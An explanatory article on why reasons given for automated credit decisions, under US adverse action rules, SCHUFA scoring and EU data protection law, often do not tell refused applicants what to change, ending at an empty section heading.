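# Why explanations of automated credit and other decisions often do not tell people what to change

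## Why can an accurate reason for a refusal be useless to the person refused?

Credit scoring turns facts about a person into a number that predicts whether they will repay a debt. Lenders use the number to decide who gets credit, how much, and at what price. The facts used in the calculation, such as income, savings, and years at the current address, are called features. When a US lender refuses an application or worsens the terms of an existing account, the law generally requires it to send an adverse action notice, which gives the main reasons for the decision. European data protection law gives people a right to information about how such scores work.

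A reason for a refusal can be accurate without telling the person what to change. A lender gives a correlational reason when it names a feature because the feature predicts repayment, without claiming that changing it would have any effect. An actionable reason is something the person can change to alter the decision. A correlational reason may not tell the person whether they have recourse, which is the ability to turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one through their own actions.

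### A credit limit and other people's shopping

In October 2008 Kevin Johnson, who ran a public relations firm in Atlanta, received a letter from American Express saying it had lowered his credit limit from $10,800 to $3,800. According to *'GMA' Gets Answers* (2009), an ABC News investigation by Cuomo, Shaylor and colleagues, Johnson said he had never paid late and rarely carried a balance. His FICO score, the standard US credit rating, was 764 out of 850.

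One reason American Express gave in the letter was that other customers who had used their cards at places where Johnson had recently shopped "have a poor repayment history with American Express." The company could not or would not tell him which purchases it meant, according to The New York Times' *American Express Kept a (Very) Watchful Eye on Charges* (2009). Johnson posted online the names of all the merchants he had used, hoping that other cardholders would compare their lists with his and work out which ones the company meant.

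It is not entirely clear how accurate the reason was. A spokeswoman told The New York Times that the letters were "wrong to imply we were looking at specific merchants" and that the main factor in setting limits was total debt relative to the customer's resources. But the company also acknowledged that "shopping patterns" had been a "contributing factor" in some of the reductions, as Cuomo and Shaylor reported in a follow-up *'GMA' Gets Answers* story (2009), and it stopped using them because they were "confusing to card members." So shopping did count, though probably for less than the letter suggested and perhaps not at the level of individual stores.

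Congress ordered a study, the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Reductions of Consumer Credit Limits*. Staff surveyed 175 card issuers and found three that had considered the identity of a merchant where a cardholder shopped when cutting limits. Between November 2007 and November 2009, about 90,000 cardholders received notices giving that as a reason, out of nearly 14 million whom the practice could have affected. One issuer, unnamed in the report, had looked at the credit performance of other cardholders who had similar credit characteristics and shopped at the same merchants. Issuers told the Board that late payments and cash advances mattered far more than the merchant's identity.

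Suppose, though, that the reason in Johnson's letter was exactly right. He still could do nothing with it. He did not know which shops to avoid, or whether avoiding them would restore his limit, or why a man who paid his bills on time would become a better risk by buying his groceries somewhere else. A person who asks a lender "why did you refuse me?" may want to know any of these things:

1. Which features drove the score?
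2. What would change the decision?
3. What would make me likelier to repay?

A lender can use its formula to work out what drove an applicant's score, once it has chosen someone to compare the applicant with. To say what would change the decision, it also needs the pass mark and some idea of what the applicant can do. The formula does not show what would make the applicant more likely to repay, because that depends on how people's finances work. Finding that out takes evidence of what happens when people's circumstances change. Getting the favourable decision is called acceptance, while becoming more likely to have the outcome the model predicts, here repayment, is called improvement.

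A change can improve a person's chance of getting credit without improving their ability to repay it. One issuer in the survey by the Federal Reserve Board had cut the limits of cardholders with lower credit scores who had not shopped at its affiliated store, because it had found that such people fell behind more often. A cardholder who knew this might have kept their limit by making a small purchase there, but the purchase probably wouldn't have helped them pay their bills.

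### How lenders build a score

A lender starts with borrowers whose accounts it has watched for some time. For each one, it has the features recorded at the start and knows whether the person repaid. Analysts then use a statistical procedure to find the combination of features that best separates those who repaid from those who did not, and they check the result on borrowers left out of the fitting. A new applicant's score reflects how often past borrowers with similar features repaid.

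SCHUFA, a German credit bureau with data on some 68 million people, is unusually open about how its scoring works. It uses logistic regression and gradient tree boosting. Logistic regression gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features and converts the total into a probability. Gradient tree boosting adds together many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left. SCHUFA says both methods learn from examples by "extracting statistical correlations from the data." The bureau's new score looks simple because SCHUFA awards points on twelve criteria and adds them up, on a scale from 100 to 999.

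One of the twelve is how long a person has lived at the current address. According to SCHUFA's *Age of the current address*, as published in mid-2026, a person gets no points for the first seven months and six points after that. The points then rise each year to 63 in the tenth year, jump to 75 at fifteen years and reach a maximum of 94 at twenty. (The schedule may have changed since then. A new German provision on scoring took effect on 20 November 2026, according to the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), a decision by the country's data protection authorities.) SCHUFA justifies the schedule by saying that "the statistics show" a higher risk of payment difficulties among people who have moved recently.

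When a credit score counts recent moves against an applicant, it relies on a correlation between moving and failing to repay. That is enough for a lender, who has to sort applicants and doesn't need to know why the two are related. Moving may drain people's savings, people may move when they lose their jobs, or young people may both move often and earn little. Any of these would produce the same pattern among past borrowers, and the score remains useful to the lender as long as the pattern holds among next year's applicants.

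The reason for a low score is most of what matters to the person who has it. In a complaint that the German consumer federation vzbv collected for its report *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), one consumer asked, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" Another objected that consumers couldn't see which factors had changed their score or how to improve it. The federation chose especially striking cases from its members' advice centres, so they show what people ask, but not how many ask it.

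### What a feature can have to do with repayment

Some features, such as a steady income and low debt relative to income, are causes of repayment. Someone whose income rises and stays up has more money for the instalments, and so is more likely to repay. When a lender gives one of these causes as the reason for a refusal, an applicant who acts on it will tend to improve both their chance of approval and their ability to repay.

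Other features, such as late payments, returned payments and collection records, are effects of repaying or failing to repay. They are a main part of credit files, and they predict well because whatever caused the earlier trouble often persists. But removing a late payment from the file would leave the person just as likely to miss the next one. If the person starts paying on time, the record improves afterward as a result.

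A few features are partly effects of the lender's own decisions. Credit scores usually take into account the share of available credit a person is using, so cutting someone's limit can lower their score, as The New York Times pointed out. If a cardholder's limit is cut from $10,800 to $3,800, a $1,900 balance rises from 18% of the limit to 50% without any new spending.

Other factors are proxies, which share a cause with repayment but don't affect it. Johnson's shops were presumably proxies. People short of money may change where they shop and also miss payments, so where they shop can predict missed payments without causing them. CompuCredit, a lender to people with poor credit, got into trouble with the Federal Trade Commission for failing to disclose that it could cut credit limits over purchases at certain kinds of business, including pawnshops, pool halls, tyre repair shops and marriage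 counsellors. A visit to a marriage counsellor might predict default because separations are expensive, but skipping the counselling would probably not help a borrower repay.

This example also shows that acting on an accurate reason can do harm, because a proxy can be correlated with default even when the behaviour behind it makes default less likely. Robert Manning, a critic of the credit card industry, told The New York Times that a customer who shops at a dollar store may simply be looking after his money. If people who are short of money shop cheaply to keep up with their bills, cheap shopping will still be more common among people who default, because more of them are short of money. Someone who went back to the expensive supermarket to protect a credit limit would then increase the risk that the lender was trying to measure. Similarly, one of the German consumers who complained to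 vzbv's member organisations said that he lost points for switching providers, which he did regularly, after comparing prices, to save money.

Last, people cannot change some features. They cannot make their oldest credit card older or undo a past bankruptcy. Issuers in the Federal Reserve Board's survey also cut the limits of about 108,000 cardholders partly because of who had lent them their mortgage. A feature may be impossible to change whether it is a cause, an effect or a proxy. Features such as years at an address are harder to classify, because they increase with time but no effort can speed them up.

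Most real features are both a cause of repayment and a proxy for other causes. Savings help people repay because money in the bank covers the instalment in a bad month, but they are also a sign of a cautious temperament that would keep someone out of trouble anyway. The weight on savings in the score combines both effects. The fitting procedure doesn't separate them, and the lender has no need to try.

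### Seeing a long residence and bringing one about

Statisticians distinguish between observing that a feature has a value and intervening to give it that value. *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025), which compares how causal inference and explainable AI use "what if" questions, defines an intervention as an external manipulation that fixes a variable regardless of its original state. The paper distinguishes this as fundamentally different from observing the variable take that value naturally.

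In a hypothetical group of 1,000 borrowers, half have steady work and half have unsteady work. Of those with steady work, 95% repay and 80% have lived at one address for a long time. Of those with unsteady work, 75% repay and 20% have lived at one address for a long time. Time at an address has no effect of its own on repayment, so among people with the same kind of work, long-term and short-term residents repay at the same rate.

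| | Long at address | Short at address | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady work | 380 of 400 repay | 95 of 100 repay | 475 of 500 (95%) |
| Unsteady work | 75 of 100 repay | 300 of 400 repay | 375 of 500 (75%) |
| All | 455 of 500 (91%) | 395 of 500 (79%) | 850 of 1,000 (85%) |

A lender who knows only how long applicants have lived at their addresses sees just the bottom row, where long residents repay at 91% and short residents at 79%. On 500 loans, the lender would have 45 defaults if it lent to long residents and 105 if it lent to short residents, so "You have not lived at your address for long" would be an accurate reason for a refusal.

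Now suppose a housing scheme keeps everybody at the same address until all 1,000 count as long residents. The scheme has given nobody a steadier job, so the 500 people in steady work still repay at 95% and the 500 in unsteady work still repay at 75%. The total is 850 loans repaid, the same as before. If long residence itself caused the 12-point gap, the 500 former short residents would have started repaying at 91%, and 60 more loans would have been repaid.

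In the notation of causal inference, where "do" marks an intervention:

P(repay | long) = 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.91

P(repay | do(long)) = 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.85

The two lines use the same repayment rates and differ only in the share of people with steady work. That share is 80% among people who are already long residents, but it stays at 50% when the scheme turns everyone into a long resident, because keeping people where they live does not change whether they have steady work.

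A proxy's weight depends on which other features the model includes. A logistic regression fitted to these borrowers with address as the only feature gives long residence a weight of about 0.99 on the log-odds scale (the logarithm of the odds of repaying). Adding steady work as a second feature reduces the weight on address to zero, because address makes no difference within each row of the table. So a lender with good records of the causes would rely less on proxies, but lenders often have no such records. The Federal Reserve Board noted that card issuers did not generally keep verified or up-to-date information on their cardholders' incomes, which leaves room for proxies such as shops and addresses.

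The lender could not discover from its address data that staying put has no effect on repayment. In a different population, work might be irrelevant and long residence might itself raise a person's chance of repaying from 79% to 91%. The bottom row of the table would be the same, but the housing scheme would work. Adding employment records settles the question here only because the example makes work the only shared cause of long residence and repayment. With real borrowers, there might always be another shared cause that nobody recorded. Shmueli and colleagues make the general point that correlations in the training data are not guaranteed to match the causal structure of the world, and that recommendations drawn from them can lead people to make changes that have no effect.

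Time at an address can still be a useful feature and an honest reason for a refusal. Moving may well do some harm of its own, since it costs money and can mean a gap between jobs. But the points on SCHUFA's schedule measure the whole difference in past behaviour between people with long and short residences, whatever the causes, so they don't show how much harm moving itself does.

### One applicant

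Consider a lender with a scoring rule much simpler than any real one:

score = 1 point per $1,000 of income + 5 points per year at the address + 2 points per $1,000 of savings

An applicant needs 70 points to pass. One applicant has an income of $40,000, has lived at the same address for one year and has savings of $5,000. These earn 40 + 5 + 10 = 55 points, so the lender refuses.

The applicant is 15 points short. An extra $15,000 of income alone would make up the difference, as would three more years at the address or $7,500 more in savings. So would a combination, such as one more year at the address and $5,000 more in savings.

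Knowing the whole formula is not enough to identify which feature drove the refusal, because the answer also depends on whom the applicant is compared with. Income supplies 40 of the applicant's 55 points, so in one sense it counted in the applicant's favour more than anything else. Yet it is also where the applicant loses the most points compared with people who earn $80,000. If the comparison is with people who earn about the same but have lived in one place for ten years, the applicant falls short because of the address instead.

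The applicant cannot learn from the formula how to become more likely to repay. If address works as it did among the 1,000 borrowers, staying at the same address for three years would get the applicant a loan without making repayment any more likely. The extra $7,500 would probably help with repayment if the applicant had saved it. If the applicant's brother had lent it for the week of the application, the score would rise by the same 15 points, but the applicant would have another debt to repay.

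### Features are not actions

The list of single changes also assumes that each change corresponds to something a person can do. Applicants can't directly add $15,000 to the "income" in their file. They can change jobs, ask for raises, work more hours or wait, and these actions change several features at once. This is the first objection that *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) raises to explanations that pick out a few features. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan grant that the step from feature to action is often easy. Someone who hears that they have too many lines of credit can cancel a card. But they worry that the step seems easy only because the reader already has a causal model of which actions change which features.

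In the main example, a lender considers two features, income and length of employment. It tells a rejected applicant how much more income would have been enough if nothing else had changed. The applicant takes a new job that pays the required amount, but their length of employment resets to zero and they are still rejected. Another applicant stays in the same job and waits for a raise. The raise is smaller than the one the lender named, but this applicant is approved because their length of employment has also increased. The lender's figure was correct for a change in income alone, but neither applicant could raise their income without also changing their length of employment.

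The helpful reason can also depend on timing, even when the formula, the pass mark and the applicant's file stay the same. In a variation by Barocas and colleagues, the applicant would qualify with either $5,000 more income or six more months in the job. If a raise would take six months of gruelling work, the effort is pointless, since the applicant would qualify by then anyway. If the applicant needs the money now and has an offer from another employer, income may be the useful reason to give.

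The applicant with 55 points has the same problem. Suppose the notice gives income as the reason, and the applicant somehow learns that $15,000 more would be enough. The applicant takes a $55,000 job in another city, moves, and applies again. The new score is 55 points for income, none for the address and 10 for savings, for a total of 65, so the applicant is refused again. If the move took $2,500 from savings, the score is 60. Had the applicant stayed at home, received a raise of $1,000 a year and saved $1,000 a year, the score would have been 63 after one year and 71 after two, even though no feature would have changed by the amount on the list.

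A feature that the lender did not mention can hurt the applicant. Barocas and colleagues describe a woman who is told to raise her income and reduce her debt, but is not told to stay in her job. She may not even know that the model considers length of employment. A short list of reasons leaves out the things that a person must *not* change, and people often change such things for reasons unrelated to credit. A new job may come with better health insurance, for example. Turning it down to protect a credit score could easily be a mistake, and the lender cannot know whether it would be.

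A feature can also change without the action that the lender had in mind, as with the brother's $7,500. Barocas and colleagues treat this sort of gaming as another case of the gap between features and actions, because an applicant can raise a number in ways the lender did not expect. Some of these ways are honest. A consumer whose case appears in the report by vzbv wanted SCHUFA to correct the age it had recorded for his home address, and learned that he would first have to pay for an official certificate of residence. The correction would lengthen his recorded residence without his having to live there any longer.

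Barocas and colleagues conclude that the only way to rule out impossible advice, gaming and unnoticed side effects is to build the model from features that figure directly in the causes of the outcome. That condition seems too strong if the aim is only to get people accepted. To warn the applicant with 55 points about the job in another city, the lender needs to know that moving house resets the count of years at the address, but not what makes people repay. Advice on acceptance requires knowing how actions change features. A score built to predict does not contain this knowledge, but much of it is common sense or bookkeeping. The score also does not contain knowledge of how actions change repayment itself, which the lender would need to advise people on becoming more likely to repay. This is harder to learn, and structural causal models, which are sets of equations for how each variable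 arises from its causes, are meant to capture it.

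## What must a US lender tell someone it refuses?

US law requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal, but not to advise people on how to get accepted or become more likely to repay. Two federal statutes govern these reasons. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex, age and marital status, and Congress amended it in 1976 to make lenders explain refusals. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) covers the files and scores that credit bureaus sell. When a lender uses a bureau's score against someone, the FCRA entitles that person to know the score and what lowered it.

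### Two laws and two lists

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out the detailed rules under ECOA in Regulation B, where § 1002.9 covers notices. Once a lender has all the information it normally uses to decide on an application, it has 30 days to tell the applicant the result. If it refuses, it must either send its reasons or tell the applicant how to get them.

Some cases are less clear than a plain refusal. If a bank offers a car loan with a shorter repayment period than the applicant requested, and the applicant doesn't accept this counteroffer within 90 days, the bank must send an adverse action notice. A bank doesn't have to send one to somebody who only asks about its rates. But it must if it evaluates the person's details and tells them no, even if they never filled in a form, according to *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity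 Act*, an article in Consumer Compliance Outlook, a Federal Reserve publication for banks' compliance staff.

A lender generally also has to give reasons to an existing customer when it closes that person's account or cuts their limit, as American Express did to Kevin Johnson. It does not have to give reasons when it worsens the terms for a whole class of accounts.

Regulation B requires the lender to give the specific, principal reasons for its decision. The lender can't simply say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach the qualifying score.

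The FCRA requires a separate list, of the "key factors" that lowered the person's credit score.

| | ECOA principal reasons | FCRA key factors |
|---|---|---|
| What they explain | The lender's decision | The credit score that the lender used |
| Who must give them | Lenders | Anyone who uses such a score against a person, including employers, landlords and insurers |
| Who receives them | Consumers and businesses | Consumers only |
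| How many | No fixed number | Up to four, or five if one is the number of recent inquiries about the person's file |
| Order | No set order | By their effect on the score |

The two lists can differ. Suppose a bank refuses someone with a good credit score because their income is too low for the loan. The principal reason is income, while the key factors might be high card balances and a short credit history. Paying down the cards would raise the applicant's score, but their income would still be too low. Even a score of 764 out of 850, like Johnson's, has key factors, because something kept it below 850. A lender therefore can't meet its ECOA duty by sending only the key factors. It also can't just say that it used a credit report. If it refused the applicant because of late payments in the report, it must say so.

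### What counts as a reason

The CFPB's official interpretation of the regulation includes *Comment for 1002.9*, which has nine comments on § 1002.9(b)(2), the paragraph on reasons. These comments determine much of what an applicant can learn from a notice.

Comment 2 requires reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored." (The technical literature calls these factors features.) Comment 4 applies this to credit scoring. The lender can name only features that its system scored, and it can't leave out any that was a principal reason. It must name the real feature, such as "age of automobile" in the CFPB's example, even if the applicant won't see how it relates to creditworthiness.

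Because the stated reason must be accurate, a lender can't replace an odd reason with a sensible one. If it refused an application because of the car's age, it can't cite the applicant's income instead. But a lender whose score relies on proxies then has to give reasons that are only correlated with repayment. The law accepts an accurate reason whether or not a different car would make the applicant more likely to repay.

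Under comment 3, a lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can give the reason as "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence."

Comment 1 does not require a specific number of reasons, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. Most scores use more features than that, so the lender must choose which to name. Comment 5 approves two methods. Both compare the applicant's points on each feature with an average, but each method uses the average of a different group of applicants. The comment also allows any other method that gives substantially similar results. Two lenders using the same formula could therefore name different features to the same applicant, and both would comply.

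The next three comments cover decisions that don't rest on a score alone. If a loan officer decides by judgment, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed in the applicant's record (comment 6). If a lender scores an application and then has someone review it, the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed, or from both stages if the score was borderline and the reviewer then refused (comment 7). If one fact, such as a past bankruptcy, leads to automatic refusal, the lender must name that fact (comment 8). Comment 9 distinguishes the ECOA reasons from the FCRA's key factors.

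Comment 7 sensibly stops lenders from citing a review that never took place, but it can leave an applicant who wants to try again unaware of the next obstacle. Someone who fails at the scoring stage hears only about the score. They might spend a year improving it, pass, and then learn that the loan officer objects to gaps in their employment.

### What a lawful notice can leave out

The applicant in the earlier example has 55 points under the simple scoring rule and needs 70. The lender's statement of reasons could consist of the words "income" and "length of residence." The applicant couldn't tell from these words that they were 15 points short, or that $7,500 more in savings would have been enough.

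Another applicant, who earns $14,000 more but is otherwise identical, would score 69 points. A deposit of $500 would get this person the loan. The two applicants could receive identical statements of reasons, although the first needs fifteen times as much extra savings as the second.

A lender's explanation can also omit which direction of change would help. Most people would guess that longer residence at an address is better, but the age of a car is harder to interpret. An old car might count against its owner as a sign of having little money, or a new one as a sign of a large car loan. An applicant who guessed wrong might borrow to replace a good car and end up with another debt and a worse score.

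A lender also does not have to mention in its statement of reasons what counted in the applicant's favour, such as a long-held job that the applicant would do well to keep.

The rules set a minimum, and lenders may say more. In October 2020 the CFPB held an online event where teams from the financial industry designed better electronic notices. Some proposed telling applicants how to improve their chances next time, as Consumer Compliance Outlook reports. Others suggested chatbots, customised videos and links to useful resources.

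### What Congress wanted from the notices

The senators who drafted the 1976 amendments hoped for more than a list of features. In their committee's report, quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook, they predicted a "pervasive and valuable educational benefit" because refused applicants would learn "where and how their credit status is deficient." The report's examples of reasons were a short time living in the area, a recent job change and already over-extended finances.

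All of these examples include a direction, since the residence is short and the job change is recent. A lender that writes "length of residence," as comment 3 allows, leaves out "short," the word that made the senators' example informative.

Still, even the senators' examples give applicants little to act on. A person can't undo a recent job change, and can only wait for a short residence to lengthen. Of the three, only being over-extended suggests something to work on. The senators seem to have wanted applicants to know where they stood, and perhaps assumed that most would then see what to do. The CFPB later described a more ambitious benefit, writing in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that consumers who know the specific reasons "can take steps to try to improve their credit status."

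The duty to give reasons was meant to deter discrimination as well as to educate. The Senate committee called it "a strong and necessary adjunct to the antidiscrimination purpose" of the law, because lenders who know they must explain their decisions will be less inclined to discriminate. This can work even if applicants never read the notices, since the lender still needs a reason it is willing to put in writing. Congress also expected notices to improve competition among lenders.

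Another aim was to let people correct mistakes. Naming the feature that counted against them is sometimes enough for this. Someone who has never been bankrupt and receives a notice naming bankruptcy knows something is wrong. But an applicant who is told only "length of residence" can't tell that the lender has recorded one year at the address instead of eleven. They would have to see the underlying record, and how easy that is depends partly on where the lender got it. When a consumer report contributed to a refusal, the lender must identify the company that supplied it (PYMNTS, *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny*, 2026). An applicant whose rental history counted against them therefore has different rights depending on how the lender obtained that history.

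An accurate correlational reason can deter discrimination and expose some errors. Its main weakness is that it doesn't educate applicants, at least if education means learning what to change.

### The case for short, general reasons

Lenders have a reasonable case for keeping notices brief. The CFPB doubts that a long list of reasons would help, and if a lender explained how each of several hundred features affected an application, the applicant would probably struggle to find the ones that mattered.

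Flexible rules may also help lenders reach people whom traditional scores leave out. According to CFPB research cited by Consumer Compliance Outlook, about 26 million US adults have no record at the national credit bureaus, and another 19 million have records too thin for a widely used scoring model. Lenders might be able to assess them with machine learning, or with other data such as the money going in and out of their bank accounts. In a blog post on such models, the CFPB pointed out that lenders need not explain how a feature relates to creditworthiness. A lender can thus use a model whose workings would make little sense to the applicant, as long as it can identify the main reasons for a refusal. If the law demanded a full explanation, some lenders might go back to simpler models and turn these people away.

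Giving applicants specific targets also has risks. An applicant who is told that $7,500 more in savings would be enough may save for a year and then find that the lender has raised its pass mark. Others might borrow the money for a week to qualify. In a complex model, even advice about whether to increase or decrease something can be unreliable, because opening another account might help a person with one account and hurt a person with ten.

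These are better arguments against promising applicants a result than against telling them whether something was too high or too low. "Too short a period of residence" is only three words longer than "length of residence." With a simple points system, the lender knows which way the feature counted and could tell the applicant with almost no effort. With a complex model, the lender would have to check the direction for each applicant, which is more work but still much less than predicting what would get that applicant a loan.

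### The CFPB's circulars on complex models

In May 2022 the CFPB considered lenders whose algorithms were too complex for them to identify accurately why they had refused someone. It concluded in Circular 2022-03 that these lenders still had to give specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own model was no defence. A lender could not lawfully use a model to refuse applicants if it couldn't give such reasons for the refusals.

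In the circular, the CFPB also warned about post-hoc explanation methods, which estimate after the fact what drove a model's output. It said lenders had to be able to check that these approximations of the model were accurate, and that this might be impossible for less interpretable models.

Circular 2023-03 followed in September 2023 and covered the sample forms in Regulation B, which include a checklist of common reasons for refusal. The CFPB told lenders not to tick the nearest item if it wasn't the actual reason. They had to change the form or write in the correct reason under "other" (CFPB, 2024, Federal Register version).

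One of the CFPB's examples was an algorithm that refuses someone because of their profession. The lender would probably break the law if it gave the reason as "insufficient projected income," even if it considered profession a guide to future earnings. An applicant who believed that income was the problem might take a second job, which would not improve a score that counted only profession. The true reason is harder to act on, but knowing it would save them that effort.

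In another example, similar to Johnson's case, the CFPB said "purchasing history" would probably be too vague a reason if a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where the customer shopped. The lender would likely have to give details such as the type of shop, its location or the goods bought. In support, the CFPB cited the Federal Trade Commission's complaint against CompuCredit.

If American Express had followed this guidance in 2008, Johnson might have learned which kind of shop had counted against him, but not whether avoiding it would restore his limit. In the circular, the CFPB asked lenders to identify the factor more precisely, but not to say what changing it would achieve. It noted that because lenders need not explain how a factor relates to a decision, it may be even more important for them to name the factor specifically.

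### The withdrawal and what still binds lenders

On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including both circulars. The bureau gave general reasons in its Federal Register notice (2025). It now wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced compliance burdens. It was cutting back enforcement, so it had less need for guidance, and it did not think that anyone's reliance on the documents justified keeping them. The withdrawal was "not necessarily final," since the bureau planned to review each document, but in the meantime it would not enforce or rely on any of them. Both circulars appear on the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* list, and the web page for *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) now shows only the title and a note that the content has been archived.

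The withdrawal did not change lenders' legal duties. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group that publishes legal guides for consumers' lawyers, says it left the statutes, regulations and official interpretations as they were (NCLC 2025). NCLC also argues that the CFPB did not reject the reasoning in any particular document. This is mostly right, though the CFPB did say in the notice that "many" guidance documents had adopted readings at odds with the statutes. It did not say this of either circular.

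Much of what the circulars required is also in rules that remain in force. Neither ECOA nor Regulation B exempts complex models. The official interpretation still requires accurate reasons, and under a comment on the sample forms, a lender may not tick the closest item if it isn't the factor the lender used. The CFPB's readings of particular cases have less support in the remaining rules. For example, no surviving rule expressly treats "purchasing history" as too vague, so a lender could now argue that it is specific enough. But the circulars never bound courts or lenders, and a judge who finds their reasoning persuasive can still adopt it. In August 2026, NCLC (2026) was still using the circulars' language to argue to Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee that lenders must give accurate and specific reasons when they use algorithms.

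The CFPB has since amended Regulation B itself. The bureau's summary, in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, describes a final rule of April 2026 with changes on three subjects:

- **Disparate impact.** The CFPB now says that ECOA does not cover claims about neutral practices that harm a protected group more than others.
- **Discouragement.** The ban on discouraging people from applying now focuses on statements that show an intent to discriminate.
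- **Special purpose credit programmes.** Lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to define who can benefit from these programmes for disadvantaged groups.

The GAO, Congress's audit office, reports that the rule took effect on 21 July 2026, and its description of what the rule covers also doesn't mention notices. The CFPB hasn't changed the wording of its published comments on § 1002.9 since then. congress.wiki's *Small Business Lending Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) summarises a separate rule on small-business lending, which revised subpart B of the regulation, on data collection. The section on notices is in subpart A.

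The change on disparate impact may nevertheless make notices less useful for challenging discrimination. Suppose a lender refuses many applicants from one ethnic group for "length of residence" because members of that group move more often. The notices could help those applicants discover the pattern, and a disparate-impact claim would let them challenge it without proving that the lender meant to discriminate. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reports that the CFPB has stopped using this approach to enforce ECOA. Fourteen state attorneys general disagree with the federal retreat. They maintain in the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* (September 2026) that protections against disparate impact remain enforceable, including for people seeking loans.

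### Who enforces the duty

The CFPB has always shared enforcement with other authorities. State attorneys general can bring cases, and federal bank regulators enforce consumer law at banks and credit unions with assets of $10 billion or less. Their role matters more now that the CFPB has said it will limit its own enforcement to what statutes require.

Federal Reserve officials differ in how much they worry about oversight. Governor Michael Barr has said that the weakening of the CFPB makes it harder for the Fed to oversee the financial system (American Banker, *Fed's Barr*). Michelle Bowman, the Fed's top regulator, thinks banks should decide for themselves how best to use new technologies (Campbell 2026, *Fed's Bowman*).

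In November 2026 Barr warned that rent and employment records used in lending decisions can serve as proxies for unfair lending practices, PYMNTS reported. Presumably he meant that the records can stand in for race or another protected characteristic. PYMNTS also reported that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, was giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI.

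Examiners can ask a bank for its model and compare the stated reasons with the features that lowered an applicant's score. Applicants can sue under ECOA, but they start with much less information. Someone whose notice gives "length of residence" as the reason usually can't tell from the notice whether that was the real reason.

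## What do European law and US state AI laws add?

US federal law requires reasons for decisions that involve credit or use a credit report or score, while European law ties the duty to personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018, covers nearly every organisation that handles information about people, so the same article can apply to a loan, a job application or a phone contract. Two newer European laws add explanation rights for consumer credit and for certain uses of AI. In the United States, Colorado and California are extending explanation duties to jobs, housing and other fields from 1 January 2027.

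European law and US state AI laws mostly help people understand a decision and object to it. None of these laws gives refused applicants a general right to be told what would get them accepted, though a European court judgment and one of Colorado's draft rules come close.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An organisation may still make such decisions if a contract with the person requires it, if a law authorises it or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person get a human involved, give their view and contest the decision.

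Article 15(1)(h) also gives anyone subject to a decision of this kind a right to an explanation. They can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and likely consequences of the processing. They have to ask, whereas a US lender must send its reasons or tell the applicant how to get them.

Credit bureaus could argue that the word "solely" exempted them, because they only calculated scores and banks made the lending decisions. SCHUFA, the German bureau, argued this in a case that the EU's Court of Justice decided in December 2023 (*SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, C-634/21). A bank had turned down an applicant, whom the judgment calls OQ, after SCHUFA supplied a negative assessment. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had used them. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the individual factors and their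 weights as a trade secret.

The Wiesbaden court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges reasoned that otherwise the bureau would owe no explanation because it had made no decision, and the bank couldn't give one because it didn't know how the bureau had arrived at the score.

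The judgment closed that gap only for scores that largely determine the decision. The Court did not say how heavily a lender must rely on a score to "draw strongly" on it. A bank whose loan officers read the whole application, and sometimes approve people with low scores, can argue that it does not draw strongly on the score. If the argument succeeds, neither the bank nor the bureau has made a solely automated decision, and the applicant can't insist on information about the logic.

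### What a bureau has to explain

In the second case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found CK insufficiently creditworthy. CK asked the bureau for information about the logic behind the assessment. The dispute over what the bureau had to disclose reached the Court of Justice, which ruled in February 2025 (*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, C-203/22).

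According to the judgment, the bureau must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so that the person can tell which of their data the bureau used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would be enough. An organisation must explain its model even if the model is complex.

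The Court then said that a national court could, for example, find it clear enough if the bureau told the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result. This is close to what computer scientists call a counterfactual explanation.

For the applicant with 55 points, such a statement might be that $7,500 more in savings would have been enough. It would give the direction of change and the size of the shortfall, and a US notice can leave out both.

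But the Court offered this as one acceptable method, and it did not say which data to vary. A lender could tell the applicant that more savings would have changed the decision, or that three more years at the same address would have, which the applicant can only wait for. Neither statement would commit the lender to using the same pass mark next year.

The Court also held that the GDPR does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied people access to information whenever disclosure would endanger a trade secret. A company that claims secrecy must show the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Before this ruling, a company such as SCHUFA could cite secrecy and leave the applicant to sue without knowing what the company was withholding.

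### The new right for borrowers

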